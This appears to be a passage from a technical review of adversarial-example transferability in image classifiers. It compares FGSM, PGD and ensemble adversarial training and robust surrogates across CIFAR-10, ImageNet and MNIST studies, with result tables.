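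When Mądry and colleagues made the examples with FGSM instead of PGD, an FGSM-trained victim correctly classified 92.2% of those made on an FGSM-trained surrogate, compared with 90.3% of clean images. A clean-trained victim classified 75.8% of them correctly, 19 points below its clean accuracy. This would be expected if both FGSM-trained networks had learned to use the same label information in the perturbation, perhaps the class-specific triggers that Zhao and colleagues propose.

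Both findings come from collapsed networks, which have no accuracy under white-box PGD, so they are weak evidence about healthy FGSM training. The overlap also varies with network size. Two narrower FGSM-trained networks kept 40.3% accuracy against each other's PGD examples, although white-box PGD reduced their accuracy to zero too. With PGD training, width had the opposite effect, and accuracy between copies rose from 57.7% for the narrow design to 64.2% for the wide one. Mądry and colleagues conclude that larger networks and stronger training attacks both make examples transfer less, but their FGSM-trained pairs on CIFAR-10 are an exception.

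### Single-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ImageNet, with single-step attacks at a budget of 16/256. The table gives the victims' error rates, so a higher number means a more successful attack. "Trained" means adversarially trained with a single-step attack.

| Victim | Clean images | Inception v4 surrogate | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, trained |
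|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 43.8% | 69.6% (itself) | 36.4% | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| Inception v3, trained | 22.0% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 26.6% (itself) | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 30.8% | 50.7% (itself) | 31.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 19.8% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 21.4% (itself) |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of adversarial examples made with its own gradient, and 36.3% of those made on an undefended Inception v4. The transferred examples therefore raise its error about three times as much as its own do. An attacker who can see the weights should never do worse than one who cannot, so this result is a sign of gradient masking. It also overturned a conclusion of Kurakin and colleagues, who had trained the network. They had found that it resisted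 single-step attacks and that multi-step attacks transferred poorly, and had inferred that it would be safe from black-box attackers.

The trained networks are also poor surrogates. Against the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, examples from the ordinary Inception v3 give 38.0% error and examples from the trained one give 30.8%. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument that single-step training weakens the attack itself. The exception is the trained Inception ResNet v2, which is as good a surrogate against the trained Inception v3 as any undefended network, at 35.9% error. This may reflect the shared weaknesses seen on CIFAR-10. Examples from the trained Inception v3 show no such effect against the trained Inception ResNet v2.

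The randomised single-step attack exposes gradient masking well in white-box tests, but it doesn't help when attacking one network with examples made on another, because its examples transfer less well than those from the plain single-step attack.

A smaller experiment on MNIST comes closer to isolating a cause. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with FGSM twice, with and without input dropout, which blanks a random fraction of the pixels during training. Without dropout, the network misclassified 4.3% of its own FGSM examples and up to 17.9% of those made on other networks. With dropout, the figures were 11.6% and 8.9%. A network's own examples should cause more errors, as they did here, when its gradients produce effective attacks. Both runs used one attack step. Tramèr and colleagues think that the random blanking makes the training perturbations more varied. Dropout gave only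 marginal benefit in their other architectures, and earlier work had found that it considerably lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training is a more general remedy that makes some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, so the network being trained cannot influence them. In each batch, single-step adversarial examples replaced half the images. These examples were made on a randomly chosen network, either the one in training or one of two or three ordinary networks that had finished training earlier and stayed fixed.

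The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once and stored, so a batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. However, Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge instead of 187, partly because the batches were smaller.

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a bound borrowed from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies what happens when test data differ from training data. With high probability,

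| training loss − loss under a new attack | ≤ d + 2R + (a term that shrinks like 1/√N)

Here N is the number of training examples, R measures how flexible the family of networks is, and d measures how far the new attack differs from the training attacks. Two networks from the family may agree on images at different rates under the new attack and under a training attack. The value of d is the largest such gap for any pair, averaged over the training attacks. The bound gives a useful guarantee when d is small, as it may be for examples from another undefended network. An attacker who uses the victim's own weights can make d large, and then the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes training on the fixed networks' examples alone, which is simpler than the training actually used.

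The test used three networks that had not been used in training. It included five kinds of attack on each network and on all three together, and the worst error was recorded.

| Network | Clean error | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
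| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

On Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack adds 6.8 points to the clean error after ensemble adversarial training, compared with 14.7 after plain single-step training. Adding a third fixed network barely helped Inception v3 and left it much weaker against single-step attacks made on itself, which appeared less often in its training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from generating attacks independently of the weights being trained, and only a little from the variety of perturbations. On MNIST the method helped most architectures, but the worst error of one fully connected network rose from 32.5% to 38.6%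 when it was trained with a single fixed network.

The Inception ResNet v2 network was entered in a 2017 competition in which teams attacked each other's defences without seeing the weights. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images and 97.9% on clean ones. Its weights were then published, and most of the top entries in the final round built on them.

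Networks trained with ensemble adversarial training remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks, but they show that a network trained on single-step examples is not necessarily vulnerable to examples made on another network. Tramèr and colleagues cite a later study on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which ensemble training often protected better than training on iterative attacks against another kind of black-box attack, which used a generative network to produce perturbations.

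### Robust networks as surrogates

In the CIFAR-10 grid, a clean-trained network keeps 79.7% accuracy on examples made on a PGD-trained network, so the PGD-trained network is by far the worst surrogate for attacking clean-trained networks. Later studies appear to reach the opposite conclusion.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made adversarial examples on surrogate networks, using the public ImageNet ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues, which were trained with PGD at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The attacks used 300 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Most were targeted, meaning that they succeeded only if the victim assigned one particular wrong class. Against VGG16, a convolutional network, the success rate was 40.0% with an ordinary surrogate, 78.8% with one trained at a budget of 0.1, and 62.4% with one trained at a budget of 1. Against ViT, a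 transformer, the rates with the same three surrogates were 3.9%, 33.4% and 36.0%.

Making the surrogate slightly robust greatly improved transfer, at least to convolutional victims, but making it more robust helped less. Against adversarially trained victims, examples made on ordinary surrogates almost always failed, and success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

Springer and colleagues altered images until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to each one as it did to a quite different image, then checked whether the victim's last hidden layer also responded to the two images alike. With NASNetLarge as the victim, the cosine similarity between its two responses was 0.36 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.54 for one adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.27 for one trained at a budget of 5. They infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that every ordinary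 network also uses, and that very robust ones ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks depend on.

On CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues found that surrogates overlapped most with victim networks when trained at ℓ2 budgets of roughly 0.03 to 0.1. At a budget of 1, the surrogate shared less with each of ten victims than an ordinary surrogate did. Mądry and colleagues trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a perturbation that moves all 3,072 pixel values by that much has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The two norms are not interchangeable, but these networks are clearly well past the peak, which accounts for most of the conflict between the two groups' results.

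Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so an example depends less on quirks of the surrogate, and this benefit keeps growing with the budget. But training also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. In the lower bound on transfer that they use, the penalty for this is proportional to √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two networks' gradients on any image, so it is zero when the gradients always agree. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small budgets but not at large ones. They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples lie off the distribution of natural images, so the network in effect trains on different data.

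The other challenge comes from Awad and colleagues, who adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table shows the average accuracy of the larger networks.

| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
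|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

They call it a paradox that a defence makes networks better surrogates for attacking each other. The effect is large for robust victims, which agrees with the earlier work. In the CIFAR-10 grid, too, only examples made on another PGD-trained network greatly reduced a PGD-trained victim's accuracy.

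The studies disagree about ordinary victims, on which adversarially trained surrogates are ahead by 6 points on average and in 27 of 32 pairings. Three of the five exceptions pair two networks from the same family. For instance, examples made on a small ordinary DenseNet reduce a larger ordinary DenseNet's accuracy to 8.5%, while examples made on an adversarially trained version of the small network reduce it to 12.0%. Mądry and colleagues attacked networks of the same or nearly the same design as the surrogate, where an ordinary surrogate has this advantage. The studies also differ in many other ways.

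| Study | Surrogate's training | Transferred attack | Victim's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD-7, ℓ∞ budget 8/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7, any wrong class, 8/255 | Same, or a wider or narrower version |
| Springer and colleagues | PGD, ℓ2 budgets 0.01 to 5, ImageNet | 300 steps, mostly one chosen class, 16/255 | Mostly different |
| Awad and colleagues | "Free" training, ℓ∞ budget 2/255, ImageNet | Iterative with momentum, any wrong class, 16/255 | Mostly different |

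Awad and colleagues trained the networks in the last row with the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, although they introduce adversarial training through the min-max formula and PGD. The free method, as used here, repeats each batch four times. Each repeat computes one gradient and uses it both to update the weights and to move the perturbation one step of 0.6/255, with the perturbation clipped at 2/255. The perturbation builds up over several steps, as in PGD, but the weights change between steps. The results are therefore not evidence that PGD's repeated steps on a fixed network make good surrogates. The four surrogates had not collapsed, since they kept between 26% and 35% accuracy under PGD-20 at their training budget.

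A transferred attack at 16/255 is also eight times as large as anything these networks trained on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at this budget an attack that accepts any wrong answer may succeed by spoiling the image, even if the two networks share no weakness. Spoiling probably doesn't fully explain Awad and colleagues' results, because examples from ordinary surrogates at the same budget lowered the robust victims' accuracy by only 16 points, against 51 for examples from robust surrogates. It could still contribute if perturbations made on robust networks do more visible damage.

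Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose a budget of 4/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, and count only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. Under these rules, plain PGD examples still transferred between robust classifiers but transferred poorly between a robust and an ordinary network of the same architecture, so the type of training mattered more than the architecture. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a similar result from an ablation. Removing ordinary networks from a pool of surrogates hardly affected attacks on adversarially trained victims, and removing adversarially trained networks hardly affected attacks on ordinary victims, whereas removing one architecture family usually weakened attacks on the other.

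It is less clear how much robust surrogates help an attacker. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the gradients of robust victims align better with those of robust surrogates, even across very different architectures. Yet adding a robust surrogate to the attack raised its success rate by at most 6.4 points, and the best attack fooled the strongest defence only 12.5% of the time. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, among 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks, a surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in how well its examples transferred.

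None of these experiments compares a PGD-trained surrogate with an FGSM-trained one that avoided catastrophic overfitting. At the small perturbation budgets where Springer and colleagues found the best surrogates, training with one attack step should work about as well as training with several.

### A single-step network that did not collapse

One study did use a healthy single-step network as the victim. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, added a penalty to FGSM training on CIFAR-10:

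R = ‖ ∇ₓL(x + ε·s) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖₂

where s is the sign of the gradient at the image x. The penalty measures how much the gradient changes between the image and its FGSM example. GradAlign compares the image with a random point instead and considers only directions, while this penalty also counts changes in the gradient's length. Without it, their FGSM network had the marks of a collapse, with 90.8% accuracy on FGSM examples and 9.1% under PGD. With it, accuracy under white-box PGD was 45.8%, compared with 44.4% for a network trained with 20-step PGD, in half the training time.

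They then attacked both kinds of network with PGD examples made elsewhere, again at 8/255. The table gives the victims' accuracy.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, penalised FGSM | ResNet-34, PGD | ResNet-34, penalised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 77.1% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-34 | 73.5% | 77.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
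| PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 44.4% (itself) | 60.6% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| PGD-trained ResNet-34 | 55.4% | 57.7% | 46.9% (itself) | 58.2% |

The single-step network is more accurate than the PGD-trained one in every entry except the two white-box ones, by between half a point and four points. On ResNet-18, its higher clean accuracy (78.9%, against 74.6% for the PGD-trained network) explains the lead. On examples made with the PGD-trained ResNet-34, the single-step network's accuracy falls 21.2 points below its clean accuracy, and the PGD-trained network's falls 19.2 points.

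Huang and colleagues conclude that their network learns features similar to those of PGD training and unlike those of ordinary training. The accuracies alone are weak support, since two networks can score alike for different reasons. A fairer test is to divide the accuracy lost to transferred examples by the accuracy lost to a white-box attack, much as Wang, Zheng and colleagues do when they compare target networks of unequal robustness. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 loses 19.2 points to transferred examples and 30.2 to the white-box attack, and the single-step one loses 21.2 and 33.1, a ratio of 64% for both. Relative to a white-box attack, examples made on a PGD-trained network are thus about as effective against a healthy single-step network as against another PGD-trained one.

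That figure comes from one pair of networks and one surrogate. Huang and colleagues also made no examples on the single-step network, so their study does not show whether PGD-trained networks are equally vulnerable to attacks made on that network.
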